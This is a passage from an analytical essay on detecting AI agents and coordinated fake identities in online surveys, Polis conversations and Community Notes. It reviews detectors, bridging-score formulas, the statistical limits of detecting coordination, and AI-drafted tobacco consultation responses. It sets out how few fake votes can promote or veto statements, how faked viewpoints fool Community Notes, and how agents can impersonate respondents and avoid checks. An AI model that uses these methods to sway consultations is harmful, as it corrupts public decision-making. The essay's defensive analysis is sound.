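| reCAPTCHA v3, which scores each session for signs of automation | 2 of 9 | 0% to 60% |
| Record of attempts to paste text | 2 of 9 | 0% |
| One type of instruction hidden from human readers | 5 of 9 | 0% |
| Checkbox that people cannot see | 1 of 9 | 3% to 95% |
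| Question about a picture that resembles a visual illusion | 0 of 9 | 0% to 43% |
| Question asking whether the respondent used AI | 0 of 9 | 0% to 40% |

No single check caught all nine agents, but reCAPTCHA, the paste record and the hidden instruction together did. Each caught different agents in every one of those agents' runs, so all 360 runs would have failed at least one of the three.

That result is not very reassuring, because it's easy to choose the right three checks after seeing the results, and Rilla and colleagues did not adapt the agents to avoid them. People also often paste text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports that up to 45 per cent of participants in an earlier study by Rilla's group copied or pasted text. Someone who writes an answer in another program and pastes it into the survey would look like a commercial agent.

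Free text separated agents from people best. Participants had typed up to five words or phrases they associated with AI and explained how they rated their own expertise. Rilla and colleagues converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how far each agent's average was from the human average, allowing for how much people vary. The median distance was 21.1 for the free agents, 16.9 for the mixed ones and 16.0 for the commercial products. Response times and numerical ratings separated agents from people much less clearly, and the free agents were the closest to people in their timing.

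These distances describe averages over 40 runs, so they do not show how often an organiser would judge a single respondent correctly. The comparison with timing may also exaggerate the advantage of text. This kind of distance tends to grow with the number of measurements unless the analysis corrects for it, and the representation of a text contains hundreds of numbers, while a response time is only one.

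### Recognising one agent from its writing

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested whether AI imitations of individual respondents could be detected. They took human answers from three surveys conducted before language models became widely available and had AI agents imitate the people who wrote them. Existing detectors of machine-written text did little better than chance on these imitations. These detectors classify each answer separately, and many survey answers are only a few words long.

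Wang and colleagues instead examined all of a respondent's written answers together. They measured the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths varied, how closely the answers followed the wording of the questions, and how many questions the respondent answered. Agents tended to write answers of similar length and to fill in optional boxes that people leave empty. In one survey, agents typically answered ten written questions, while people answered two.

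Each measure produces an anomaly score:

score = (respondent's value − human median) / typical human deviation

The human median and typical deviation come from as few as five responses known to be genuine. The typical deviation is the median distance from that median. The score's sign is reversed for measures on which agents have lower values than people. For example, if the shortest answers of five people have 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 words, the median is 2 and the typical deviation is 1, so a respondent whose shortest answer has six words scores (6 − 2) / 1 = 4. The detector uses the highest of the four scores, so disguising one habit isn't enough to escape it.

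The detector had an average AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the best existing detectors. When set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest people, it caught 27.7 per cent of the agents. At that setting, in a hypothetical exercise with 20 agents among 332 participants, it would catch five or six agents and wrongly flag about 16 people. If it were set to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of honest people, it would catch about three agents and wrongly flag about three people.

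An organiser could use these scores to decide which responses to read first, but not which to delete, because a conscientious person who answers every optional question in full sentences would have a good chance of being flagged.

### How common are survey agents?

So far, agents that can complete surveys seem to be much more common in experiments than in real surveys. In a 2026 preprint, Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific and his colleagues analysed about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent contained text that was probably not written by a human. The figure was about 16 per cent of 400 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. Gordon suspects that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were often inconsistent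 and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots that took the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure.

Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. In a test, the detector flagged all 125 responses from five AI systems and none of 124 human responses. With only 124 human responses tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4 per cent, so false alarms could account for every flag at the 12 companies. The detector may also miss agents unlike the five it was tested on. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the results because outside researchers don't have access to the tool.

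Other evidence also suggests that agents are rare. Stephanie Chen, Oleg Urminsky and colleagues estimated the threat across survey platforms in a separate preprint, and Rilla and colleagues cite both preprints as evidence that agents remain rare on most platforms. Xu and Malkin found no agents among 250 participants in the summer of 2025, before such tools were widely available. They found that fewer than 10 per cent of participants on Prolific appeared to have used a language model for written answers, compared with more than 80 per cent on MTurk, but they had no independent way to confirm who had used one.

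Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate confuses three things: people who get help from a language model, agents that complete a survey after somebody gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a survey panel without human involvement. They say Westwood demonstrated only the second. An agent of the third kind would also need a credible account history and have to pass checks on its device and its behaviour across many surveys. They also criticise him for withholding his code, so others cannot verify the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply in May 2026. Gordon is one of the reply's authors, and Rothschild previously advised Prolific.

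Their distinction is useful, but it makes open consultations look worse off. An exercise that recruits through a panel, as Anthropic's did, can benefit from the panel members' histories. Anyone with the link can join an open Polis conversation, so an agent there has no panel checks to pass.

Poor profits may also help explain why agents are rare on paid panels. Rilla and colleagues paid their human participants £0.75, while the agents cost between almost nothing and $1.81 per survey, not counting hardware and setup time. Somebody who wants to influence a consultation doesn't need to make a profit, and forty responses from the most expensive agent would have cost about $72.

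### Automated respondents and shared controllers

Even with a perfect test for agents, an organiser could not tell whether the agents were working together or belonged to separate panel members who each wanted a fee. The test would also miss one person who filled in forty questionnaires by hand.

Organised human respondents can easily be mistaken for software. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by the psychologist Litman, who found a worldwide industry of people taking surveys for money. They exchanged advice on getting into surveys, and some bought and sold MTurk worker numbers. Many respondents who looked like bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little or no English.

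A test that only humans can pass would not stop one person from taking part under many false identities. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (Bleeker and Gotsch, 2025) describes a test that hides a number in a moving pattern of black and white dots. The number is visible only because it moves differently from the background. Of 182 people, 181 read it correctly, in an average of 10.7 seconds. Two leading AI models of the time failed every attempt, though newer models may do better. At that speed, one person could pass the test for forty false identities in about seven minutes.

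Finding an agent may still be informative, depending on why people take part. On a paid panel, the most likely explanation is that somebody wanted the fee. An agent in an unpaid Polis conversation is more likely to belong to somebody who wants to influence the result, though it could also belong to a curious programmer. Either way, finding one agent doesn't show how many others there are. The organiser needs evidence that connects participants, such as matching votes or shared devices.

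### What disappears without free text

Most Polis participants vote without writing anything. On most statements, any of the three possible votes could come from an honest person, so an agent only has to choose a believable one. In a written answer, it also has to choose the words, length, tone and what to leave out, and each choice can differ from what people usually do.

If an agent gives each answer as often as people do, its individual votes contribute nothing to a likelihood ratio. The organiser could still look for combinations that people seldom choose, such as support for two policies that almost nobody supports together. A crude program that answered each statement separately might produce many such combinations, but Westwood's agent took its previous answers into account. About thirty votes also provide few combinations to test, and an honest person with unusual views will produce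 some rare ones too.

Several of the checks that exposed agents also depend on text. Paste detection can't help when a participant only presses buttons, and all four of Wang and colleagues' measures come from written answers, so their detector can't be used on a record that contains only votes. When they removed half of the written questions, its average AUC fell from 0.75 to about 0.66.

Organisers could ask participants to explain a few of their votes. Zhao and colleagues suggest using written reasons to filter out careless and malicious voting on Chatbot Arena. But honest people also use language models to write. Wang and colleagues cite research in which 34 per cent of participants on a major platform said they had used one to answer open-ended survey questions. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct their grammar is still expressing their own opinion, and people writing in a second language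 may have particular reason to ask for that help. Staff could read 332 short explanations in an afternoon, but in research cited by Xu and Malkin, human readers were only slightly better than chance at recognising machine-written text.

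## How small a group can change the result, and how large must it be to be detected?

Undetected false identities do little harm if they are too few to change the result. The number needed depends on how many votes they have to outweigh, and there are usually far fewer votes on a statement than participants in the exercise. The median Polis conversation in Gelauff's data has 332 participants, but the median number of votes per statement is only 79. If 37 of 79 voters agree with a statement, its support is 47 per cent. Ten more "agree" votes raise that to 53 per cent, so a group that makes up 3 per cent of the participants can turn a minority into a majority on that statement.

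A bridging score should make this harder, because ten extra votes from one camp don't show support from the others. The attacker has to make the false identities appear to belong to the right camps. The best evidence on how hard that is comes from a fact-checking system.

### The bridging score of Community Notes

In the Community Notes system on the social network X, volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system shows a note to everybody only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a coordinated group could fake such agreement.

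The algorithm predicts every rating r, which is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", as

r ≈ a + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here a is the average rating and iᵤ is how generous rater u usually is. The rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, is a single number that in practice mostly reflects left–right politics, and fₙ is the note's leaning on the same scale. The bridging score, iₙ, is the support for note n that viewpoint can't explain. The algorithm chooses the values that bring the predictions closest to all the ratings in the database, with a penalty on large values. X publishes a note only if its score exceeds 0.40. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the note's leaning must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

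For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The line's slope is the note's leaning, and its height at viewpoint 0, minus a and iᵤ, is the bridging score. Suppose a and iᵤ add up to 0.3 and there is no penalty. If raters at −0.5 and 0.5 all give the note a 1, the line is flat and the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If raters at −0.5 give it a 1 and raters at 0.5 give it a 0, the line's height at viewpoint 0 is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Another thousand ratings of 1 from raters at −0.5 would not move the line.

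### How to fake agreement between camps

The algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, so somebody who controls several accounts can give each one a viewpoint by choosing how it rates. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 such accounts, with target viewpoints spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Each account rated 100 existing notes as a real person with its target viewpoint would. To predict those ratings, the researchers used data that X publishes to train a small neural network that predicts a note's leaning and score from its text. The viewpoints the algorithm inferred for the accounts ranged from about −0.4 to 0.4. If the accounts then all rate one note as helpful, the algorithm treats this as agreement across the political spectrum.

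Selvam and colleagues next took real notes less than two weeks old and counted how many extra ratings each would need to pass a score of 0.40. At every step they added whichever rating raised the score most. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Score before the attack | Attackers' viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
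| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (every note not yet over the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that attackers could push up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes over the threshold this way, assuming they have the most extreme viewpoints. The simulated accounts did not reach those viewpoints, and with the ones they did reach, the figure is 7.0 per cent. The attack takes ten ratings, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of votes needed to move a model up the Chatbot Arena ranking. It costs $30.50, based on a $3 monthly phone plan for each of ten accounts and about five cents of labour per rating.

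Fitting a straight line also means that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If all the raters so far are at −0.5 and gave the note a 1, a flat line at 1 fits them perfectly. If a rater at −1 then gives it a 0, the best line runs from 0 at −1 through 1 at −0.5 to 2 at 0, the middle, which raises the score. The penalty on large values dampens this effect in practice, but an attacker could occasionally use it.

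A real attack would be harder than these numbers suggest, because Selvam and colleagues tested only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. A published note attracts more raters, who may vote it down again. (Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes, which gave them good access to the system and also some interest in reporting that they had fixed it.)

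Their fix was to calculate a second score using only ratings that X had requested. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't publish the note. If X asked 1 per cent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for every rating that counted, raising the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) instead proposes giving more weight to raters whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, fit the quality estimates derived from everybody's ratings. This substantially reduced the effect of simulated attacks. In an exercise about values, it would also give less weight to honest people who disagree with the rest for reasons unrelated to their camp.

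A one-off exercise can't copy all of this. Looking for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes works because attackers want to reuse their accounts, but false identities in a consultation are needed only once. Polis already has something like X's fix, since its software, rather than the participant, chooses the next statement. But a participant can keep voting until the target statement appears. In a conversation with 128 statements drawn at random, an identity that casts 32 votes has a one in four chance of seeing a particular statement. Getting ten votes on that statement would take about forty such identities, or ten that keep voting until it appears.

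### How few votes move a Polis score?

Polis's own bridging score is simpler. As The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, the software estimates for each opinion group the probability that a member agrees with a statement, and multiplies the estimates:

score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes a neutral value of one half. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula under the name group-aware consensus. Its definition counts all votes in the denominator, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

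Suppose the large group's estimate is 0.8, and 3 of 10 voters in a small group agree. The small group's estimate is 4/12, or 0.33, and the score is 0.27. Ten false identities then join the small group and agree, so 13 of its 20 voters now agree. Its estimate becomes 14/22, or 0.64, and the score rises to 0.51, provided the grouping stays the same.

Collective Constitutional AI had two opinion groups and accepted statements down to a score of about 0.723, so a score of 0.51 would not have been enough. The median statement scored 0.70, so many statements were close to the cutoff. A hypothetical statement with 90 "agree" votes out of 100 in the larger group and 30 out of 39 in the smaller one would score 0.67 and miss the cutoff. Twelve more "agree" votes in the smaller group would raise the score to 0.724, enough to pass, while the same twelve in the larger group would raise it only to 0.68.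 An attacker therefore gains more by adding votes to the smaller group.

Blocking a statement is easier still. If 8 of 10 people in the small group agree, the score in the first example is 0.60, and ten false identities that disagree lower it to 0.33. If the software treats the ten as a separate group, that group's estimate is 1/12 and the score falls to 0.05. The Computational Democracy Project intended a small united group to have this veto, to protect minorities from the majority, but the formula gives an invented minority the same veto as a real one. A new group can't promote a statement in the same way. No group's estimate can exceed 1, so adding a group of ten supporters would slightly lower the statement's score unless the other groups changed too.

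To join the smaller group, the identities have to vote like its members. If the organiser has switched on the advanced map of opinion groups, a participant can see where the groups are and click on one to find the statements that best distinguish it. The identities don't need to vote on many statements. Participants with few votes would otherwise cluster in the middle of the map, so Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. For somebody who has voted on seven of 128 statements, the factor is 4.3.

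But an attacker can't fully control the grouping. When Gelauff regrouped the participants using the final votes, his number of groups matched Polis's reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. The number of groups has a large effect on the score: a statement that 85 per cent of every group supports scores about 0.72 with two groups and 0.44 with five. Because every statement scores lower with more groups, the ranking changes less than the scores do, and Huang and colleagues selected statements by rank.

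### A score for every pair

Ten or twelve votes can therefore be enough to change the result. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä ask how large a coordinated group must be before any method could detect it.

They start with a p-value for every pair of accounts, which measures how often two independent accounts would act as close together in time as these two did. They turn it into a score:

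score = −ln(p) − 1

A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.31 and a p-value of 0.01 gives 3.6. Among independent pairs all p-values are equally likely, so the scores average 0 with a variance of 1. Coordinated pairs have small p-values more often, and their average score is the signal strength, μ. In the model, the share of coordinated pairs with a p-value below x is

x^(1/(1 + μ))

With a signal of 0.73, about 7 per cent of coordinated pairs have a p-value below 0.01, compared with 1 per cent of independent pairs. Half of the coordinated pairs have a p-value above 0.30. A single pair therefore provides very little evidence, so a detector has to combine the evidence from many pairs.

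The scores form a table with one row and one column for each of the n participants. If the k coordinated participants were listed next to each other, their raised scores would form a square block, which statisticians call a planted block. The organiser doesn't know which rows belong together, so the block is scattered across the table. In a conversation of 332 participants, a group of ten accounts for 45 of the 54,946 pairs.

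The most thorough search adds up the scores within every possible group of k people and looks for an unusually high total. This is impractical because 332 participants can form about 4 billion billion groups of ten. One quick test adds up all the scores in the table and checks whether the total is too high. Another calculates the table's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many rows have raised scores in the same columns.

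### Three regimes

Statisticians had already worked out when such a block is detectable, and Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä adapted the results to pairs of accounts. Detection is impossible if the signal is below

the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n/k²

"Impossible" has a precise meaning here: for any test, the probability of a false alarm and the probability of missing the group add up to at least 0.34. Detection is easy if the signal is above

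the smaller of √n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

The second-to-last expression is the limit of the eigenvalue test, and the last is the limit of the test that adds up all the scores. Detection is hard between the impossible and easy regimes, where a thorough search may succeed but neither quick test does. The table shows the limits for 332 participants.

| Coordinated participants | Share of the conversation | Impossible below a signal of | Easy above a signal of |
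|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.45 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 3% | 0.88 | 2.02 |
| 20 | 6% | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 33 | 10% | 0.38 | 0.44 |

For comparison, the average signal of real operations on social media was 0.73 under a null model that allows for each account's usual hours. At that strength, among 332 participants, a coordinated group of up to 13 would be impossible to detect, a group of 14 to 25 would be hard to detect, and a group of 26 or more would be easy. The ten identities in the first Polis example and the twelve that lifted a statement over the cut-off would both be impossible to detect.

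These limits are approximate because the formulas assume large n. Solving the exact equation for 332 participants lowers the first limit from 0.88 to 0.78 for a group of ten, so a signal of 0.73 is still too weak, and from 0.38 to 0.34 for a group of 33. Even "easy" detection often fails in a conversation of this size. At a signal of 0.44, a group of 33 raises the sum of all scores by only one standard deviation. If the organiser accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest conversations, the sum test would detect this group about a quarter of the time, or about half the time at a signal of 0.73.

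A sum that is too high shows that something in the conversation is unusual, but it doesn't identify the group's members. To choose whose votes to examine, the organiser needs something like the eigenvalue test, whose limit for 33 participants is 0.57 rather than 0.44.

### Fewer people, shorter records

A small population helps the organiser in one respect, because fewer innocent pairs score highly by chance. Ten coordinated accounts among 10,000 would need a signal above 1.24 to be detectable at all and above 11.1 to be easy to detect. Among 332 accounts, those thresholds fall to 0.88 and 2.02.

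But an attacker who wants to sway a larger exercise needs more identities. If the group keeps its 3 per cent share, it has 300 members among 10,000 participants, and it is easy to detect once the signal reaches just 0.16. A group with a given share of the votes is therefore much harder to find in a small exercise than in a large one.

Short records also weaken the signal because they limit how surprising a pair's similarity can be. In the analysis of social media, two accounts that shared a single item could score at most 3.62, however closely they had acted. Votes have a similar limit. If strangers agree on each statement with probability 0.6, a perfect match on 30 statements scores 14.3, but a perfect match on eight statements scores only 3.1. If strangers agree with probability 0.9, a perfect match on eight statements has a p-value of 0.43 and scores about −0.2.

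Nobody has measured the signal of coordinated voting in a Polis conversation, but we can calculate it for hypothetical attackers. The p-value for a pair of participants is the chance that two strangers would match on at least as many statements as the pair did, assuming strangers agree on each statement with probability 0.6. The signal is the average score of a pair of false identities minus the average score of a pair of strangers.

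| What the controller does | Statements that two identities share | Signal | 10 of 332 | 33 of 332 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same answers but changes a tenth of them at random | 30 | 4.3 | Easy | Easy |
| The same | 8 | 1.3 | Hard | Easy |
| Dictates three votes and imitates everybody else on the rest | 30 | 0.4 | Impossible | Hard |

The careless controller in the first row would be easy to detect even with ten identities, although almost no two of them vote identically. An equally careless controller is hard to detect in an open-ended conversation, where two people have about eight statements in common. The controller in the last row could not be detected with ten identities.

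A "hard" or "impossible" verdict depends much more than an "easy" one on the assumption that coordinated pairs follow the model's distribution of p-values. An organiser who guessed which three statements were the target could compare votes on those alone and might do better.

### Tests on 26 real operations

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä compared their predictions with 26 labelled operations on social media. They examined seven kinds of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag. They built a network of accounts for almost every combination of operation and kind of action, plus a pooled network for each operation, making 199 networks in total. They measured the average time between two accounts' actions on the same item, rather than using a fixed time window, and compared it with the gaps in 100 randomised versions of the data.

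They randomised the times in four ways, which gave four null models.

| Null model | What it treats as ordinary | Mean signal | Networks predicted to be easy | Median F1 in those networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-modality | The period in which anybody used this kind of action | 3.43 | 84% | 0.62 |
| Uniform-account | The period in which each account was active | 2.57 | 81% | 0.66 |
| Account-activity | Each account's active days and usual hours | 0.73 | 54% | 0.56 |
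| Item-virality | The times at which all accounts used the item | 0.37 | 36% | 0.35 |

The F1 scores are for a method based on the eigenvalue test. In the networks that the theory classed as hard or impossible, the median F1 was between 0 and 0.04 under every null model. The theory therefore seems good at predicting failure, but it is less good at predicting success, because even in the easy networks a typical result had many errors.

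The comparison with 332 participants also depends heavily on the choice of null model. Under the uniform-modality model, the average signal is 3.43, which would make ten coordinated participants easy to find. The account-activity model's average of 0.73 is a better guide because that model fitted ordinary accounts more closely, but values for single networks ranged from −0.10 to 7.38. The mean was 0.06 for replies to an account and 1.61 for reposts of a post.

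The item-virality model found no signal in half of the networks. Many posts and web addresses in the data had only two users. For these, the model redrew the users' times from those same times, so their timing could not look unusual.

The researchers gave the eigenvalue method the number of accounts to look for, which an organiser wouldn't know. A simpler search that was also given the number had a median F1 of 0.59 in the easy networks under the account-activity model, while a version that had to estimate it had 0.26. Across all networks based on one kind of action, the eigenvalue method had a median F1 of 0.40 under its best null model, against 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods, though the two evaluations differed slightly.

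### Does it help to combine kinds of evidence?

In theory, if a group coordinates in M independent kinds of action with the same signal in each, adding the scores lowers every detection limit by a factor of √M. Four kinds of action would halve the limits, so a group that is undetectable in each kind separately could be detectable in the summed scores.

The gain in the 26 operations was smaller. Under the account-activity model, detection was easy in 18 of the 26 pooled networks (69 per cent), compared with 54 per cent of all networks. But every operation that was easy to detect in its pooled network was also easy to detect from at least one kind of action alone. Pairs of accounts had an average of only 1.34 kinds of action in common, and different members of an operation did different things, so adding the scores diluted the strongest kind of action with weaker ones. Recovery was also worse,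 with a median F1 of 0.12 in the pooled networks against 0.64 in the easy networks for one kind of action, partly because the pooled search had to find nearly the whole operation among more accounts.

The organiser of a one-off exercise could combine votes, arrival times and technical records, which are more nearly independent of each other than reposts and hashtags are. If each carried a signal of 0.73, their sum would behave like a single signal of 1.26, enough to move ten participants among 332 from the impossible regime to the hard regime. This assumes that the controller is equally careless in all three, but a controller who staggers the sessions to avoid a burst may well have thought about the IP addresses too.

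### Dense clusters are almost everywhere

Many studies treat a cluster as evidence of coordination if it is denser than chance would produce. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä tested this by shuffling the scores in each network and searching again. Under the account-activity model, the search found a significantly dense group in 190 of the 199 networks. Only 112 of those groups contained more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would have.

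Detection should be impossible in 51 of the networks. Of these, 47 had a significantly dense group, but only 15 of those groups beat a random selection of accounts. In the pooled networks, the eigenvalue method mostly found ordinary accounts that were more alike than the coordinated ones. The groups it returned had a median precision of 0.10, and their signal was 1.5 times that of the real operation.

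Much of this is due to the shuffle, which compares the real network with one in which high scores fall at random. In real life they don't, because people who follow the same football club or work the same night shift have high scores with each other. An organiser who reports that a cluster is "statistically significant, p < 0.05" has shown only that the participants differ from a random scatter, which is true of practically any group of people.

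### Opinion camps are blocks too

The theory assumes that the scores of different pairs are independent once the null model has been applied. The researchers acknowledge that pairs with an account in common break this assumption. The problem is much worse with votes, because a participant who agrees with everything has a raised score with every other participant who tends to agree. A single session can therefore shift dozens of scores.

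An honest opinion camp also produces the same pattern of agreement as a conspiracy. Suppose 100 honest people in a conversation of 332 agree with each other on 65 per cent of statements instead of 60. Two of them match on an average of 19.5 of 30 statements, compared with 19.2 for two false identities whose controller dictates three votes. The camp has a slightly stronger signal and many more members than the false identities. Detection is easy for a group of 100 when the signal is above about 0.05, so both quick tests would find the camp and miss the conspiracy.

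Comparing people only within their own camp would help with this, and it leaves fewer innocent pairs. For twelve false identities, the limits fall from 0.78 and 1.66 in the whole conversation to 0.62 and 0.91 in a camp of 100. But the twelve also distort the camp's baseline, and the votes they cast to get into it no longer look unusual. If the controller dictates only three votes, the signal of 0.4 is still below the lower limit. If arrival times and technical records each gave an independent signal of the same strength, the combined signal would be about 0.7, making detection hard instead of impossible.

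## How can deception be told from honest organising?

Real people who share an opinion can look the same in the data as a set of false identities, especially when they are responding to a common request. For example, a church might put the link to a consultation in its Sunday newsletter and recommend how to answer four of the statements, and sixty members might take part that afternoon. Although the church has deceived nobody, the organiser sees a burst of arrivals, sixty similar sets of votes, a shared referral link and several families who each share an IP address.

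The Computational Democracy Project would welcome the sixty churchgoers. It argues that organisers may misjudge how a camp's opinions compare with those of other groups, and that the camp's members may never have had a chance to engage with other people's opinions. These are good reasons to include the church in the conversation, but the number of churchgoers who turned up does not show how common their views are, because it depends mostly on the newsletter.

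### When turnout passes for public opinion

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, ran into this problem in late 2010, when it asked for views on revising the Tobacco Products Directive. Its *Report on the public consultation* (2011) counts 85,513 contributions, more than any earlier Commission consultation. Officials attributed much of the volume to mobilisation campaigns, including one by a group representing over 75 per cent of Italian tobacconists. Campaigners set up websites, a free telephone hotline and YouTube videos to help people take part.

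Officials called a response a duplicate if its text was longer than three words, appeared in at least six responses, and was neither petition-like nor merely copied from the consultation document. They found 46,792 duplicates, equal to about 57 per cent of the responses from citizens. The share varied widely between countries.

| Country | Responses | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 31,336 | 99% |
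| Poland | 23,711 | 0.3% |
| United Kingdom | 7,355 | 95% |
| Germany | 7,097 | 4% |
| Spain | 6,627 | 5% |

Almost every Italian response repeated a standard text, probably because of the tobacconists' campaign. A detector of matching answers would have flagged nearly all of Italy's responses. Poland sent more than three times as many responses as Germany with hardly any duplicates, so either somebody mobilised people without giving them a text, or Poles cared more about the subject. The duplicate count can't show which.

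The Commission could also compare the responses with a random sample. In a Eurobarometer survey published in May 2010, respondents were considerably more supportive of all the proposed changes than the people who answered the consultation. The Commission suggested that the consultation attracted people who expected the changes to affect them directly. If so, a head count would have misrepresented public opinion even if all 85,513 responses were sincere. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the possible revision of the Tobacco Products Directive 2001/37/EC* notes that the consultation report presented the outcome in qualitative rather than quantitative terms. This avoids the problem when the aim is to collect arguments, but it isn't an option for an exercise that has to produce a ranking or a majority.

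### Coordination is easier to find than deception

Researchers studying social media have had the same difficulty. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, point out that coordination, inauthenticity and harm are separate properties. Activists may coordinate under their real names, and a malicious person may run a single fake account without coordinating with anyone. They write that earlier studies had done well at finding coordination but had achieved "only limited results" in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

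Some researchers avoid the problem by treating exceptional coordination as malicious in itself. Others check whether the group also spreads propaganda. That check would work badly in an exercise about values, where people may sincerely believe a campaign's slogans.

Cinelli and colleagues do not try to separate the two kinds either. They measured how similar each pair of accounts was in what they retweeted about the 2019 UK general election, and classed an account as coordinated if it belonged to one of the most similar 1 per cent of pairs. This rule would label some accounts coordinated in any dataset, because there is always a top 1 per cent. The accounts labelled coordinated retweeted sooner than others and drew in slightly more users. A troll farm might do this, but enthusiastic party volunteers presumably would too.

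### Thirteen states and a control group

A dispute about state propaganda shows how easily ordinary behaviour can be mistaken for a conspiracy. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed campaigns. They reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states, such as Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran. However, they assumed that every interaction between two state-backed accounts was coordinated. An Iranian campaign account retweeting a Russian one counted as coordination, even if thousands of ordinary users had retweeted the same post. These interactions were also rare. The Cuban accounts made 6,649 of them, equivalent to about 0.14 per cent of their 4.8 million tweets.

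Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added the missing comparison with ordinary users. They studied 26 campaigns from 16 countries, along with control accounts that discussed the same topics over the same period. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) describes how researchers gathered such controls. They searched Twitter for hashtags the campaign accounts used, kept users who were active at the same time, and collected up to 100 tweets from each.

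For retweets and replies, Pantè and colleagues scored each account's interest in another state's campaign as

suspiciousness = (S / T) × (S / P)

where S is the number of times the account retweeted or replied to that campaign, T is the account's total number of retweets or replies, and P is the number of original posts that the campaign published. An account that sends 10 of its 50 retweets to a campaign with 200 posts scores 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. An account that sends 10 of its 5,000 retweets to a campaign with 20,000 posts scores one in a million. Both made ten retweets, but the second could easily have come across the posts by chance.

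They then tested whether campaign accounts tended to score higher than control accounts, and did the same for five measures of similarity between accounts, such as shared hashtags and near-simultaneous retweets. None of the 197 tests found a significant difference. In a simple map of contacts between states, the Egypt–UAE campaign had seemed connected to the one from Qatar, but testing that connection against the controls gave p-values of 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. The lowest p-value among the pairs they listed as potentially coordinated was 0.39.

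This doesn't prove that the states acted separately. The test compares whole groups of accounts, so it could miss a few accounts that acted as go-betweens. Pantè and colleagues acknowledge that choosing controls by hashtag can capture a conversation broader or narrower than the campaign's. The controls may also include campaign accounts that Twitter never identified, which would make coordination look more ordinary than it is. Still, the original claim held up only because nobody had checked how often other users did the same things.

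Suppose a church newsletter tells readers about a consultation and recommends how to vote. The natural controls for these churchgoers are religious participants who heard about the consultation some other way. If the churchgoers' votes match one another no more closely than the controls' votes do, there is little reason to suspect coordination. If they match more closely, the newsletter's recommendation probably had an effect. Neither result would show whether the church hid anything.

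### A tobacco company's drafting tool

A second dispute about European tobacco rules tests the distinction in a case involving real people. In May and June 2026 the Commission invited comments on another revision of its tobacco laws and received 82,168 contributions from 138 countries, according to Mediafax's *Viitorul reglementării tutunului în UE*. The tobacco company Philip Morris had put up posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a QR code, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026). The code led to a tool that asked multiple-choice questions and used AI to write a first-person text, which the customer could send to the Commission. *Criticism of the EU Commission over the public consultation on tobacco* (Magenta, 2026) reports that British American Tobacco and the pro-vaping website Clearing the Air also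 campaigned to get consumers to respond, and that the industry's effort included AI-assisted tools.

Two Dutch news organisations, NOS and Pointer, ran more than 65,000 of the responses through Pangram, a detector of machine-written text. Torbidoni (2026) reports in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* that 35 per cent were almost certainly written entirely by AI, as were 71 per cent of the 786 Dutch responses. DutchNews puts the overall share at about 30 per cent. NL Times reports in *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated* (2026) that nine in ten Dutch-language responses appear to have come from the company's system.

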